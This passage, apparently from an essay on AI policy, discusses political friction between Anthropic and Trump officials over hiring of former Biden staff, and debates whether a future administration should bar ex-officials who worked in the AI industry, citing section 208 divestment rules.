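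Hostility to Anthropic had been building for some time. Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, reported that Anthropic had annoyed Trump officials working on AI by hiring several former Biden staff. The company then nearly hired a Republican as its chief lobbyist, but decided to promote someone internally instead. Its recruitment of Liddell and Huang in 2026 suggests it has since tried to repair the relationship.

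A change of government would not necessarily help. Dardari argues against letting former Biden officials return to government after working for any company in the AI industry. If a future Democratic administration took that advice, it would exclude some of the few people with experience of both frontier AI and federal policy. It would also avoid officials who may still own shares in the companies they regulate, although section 208 already requires them to sell those shares or stay out of the decisions.
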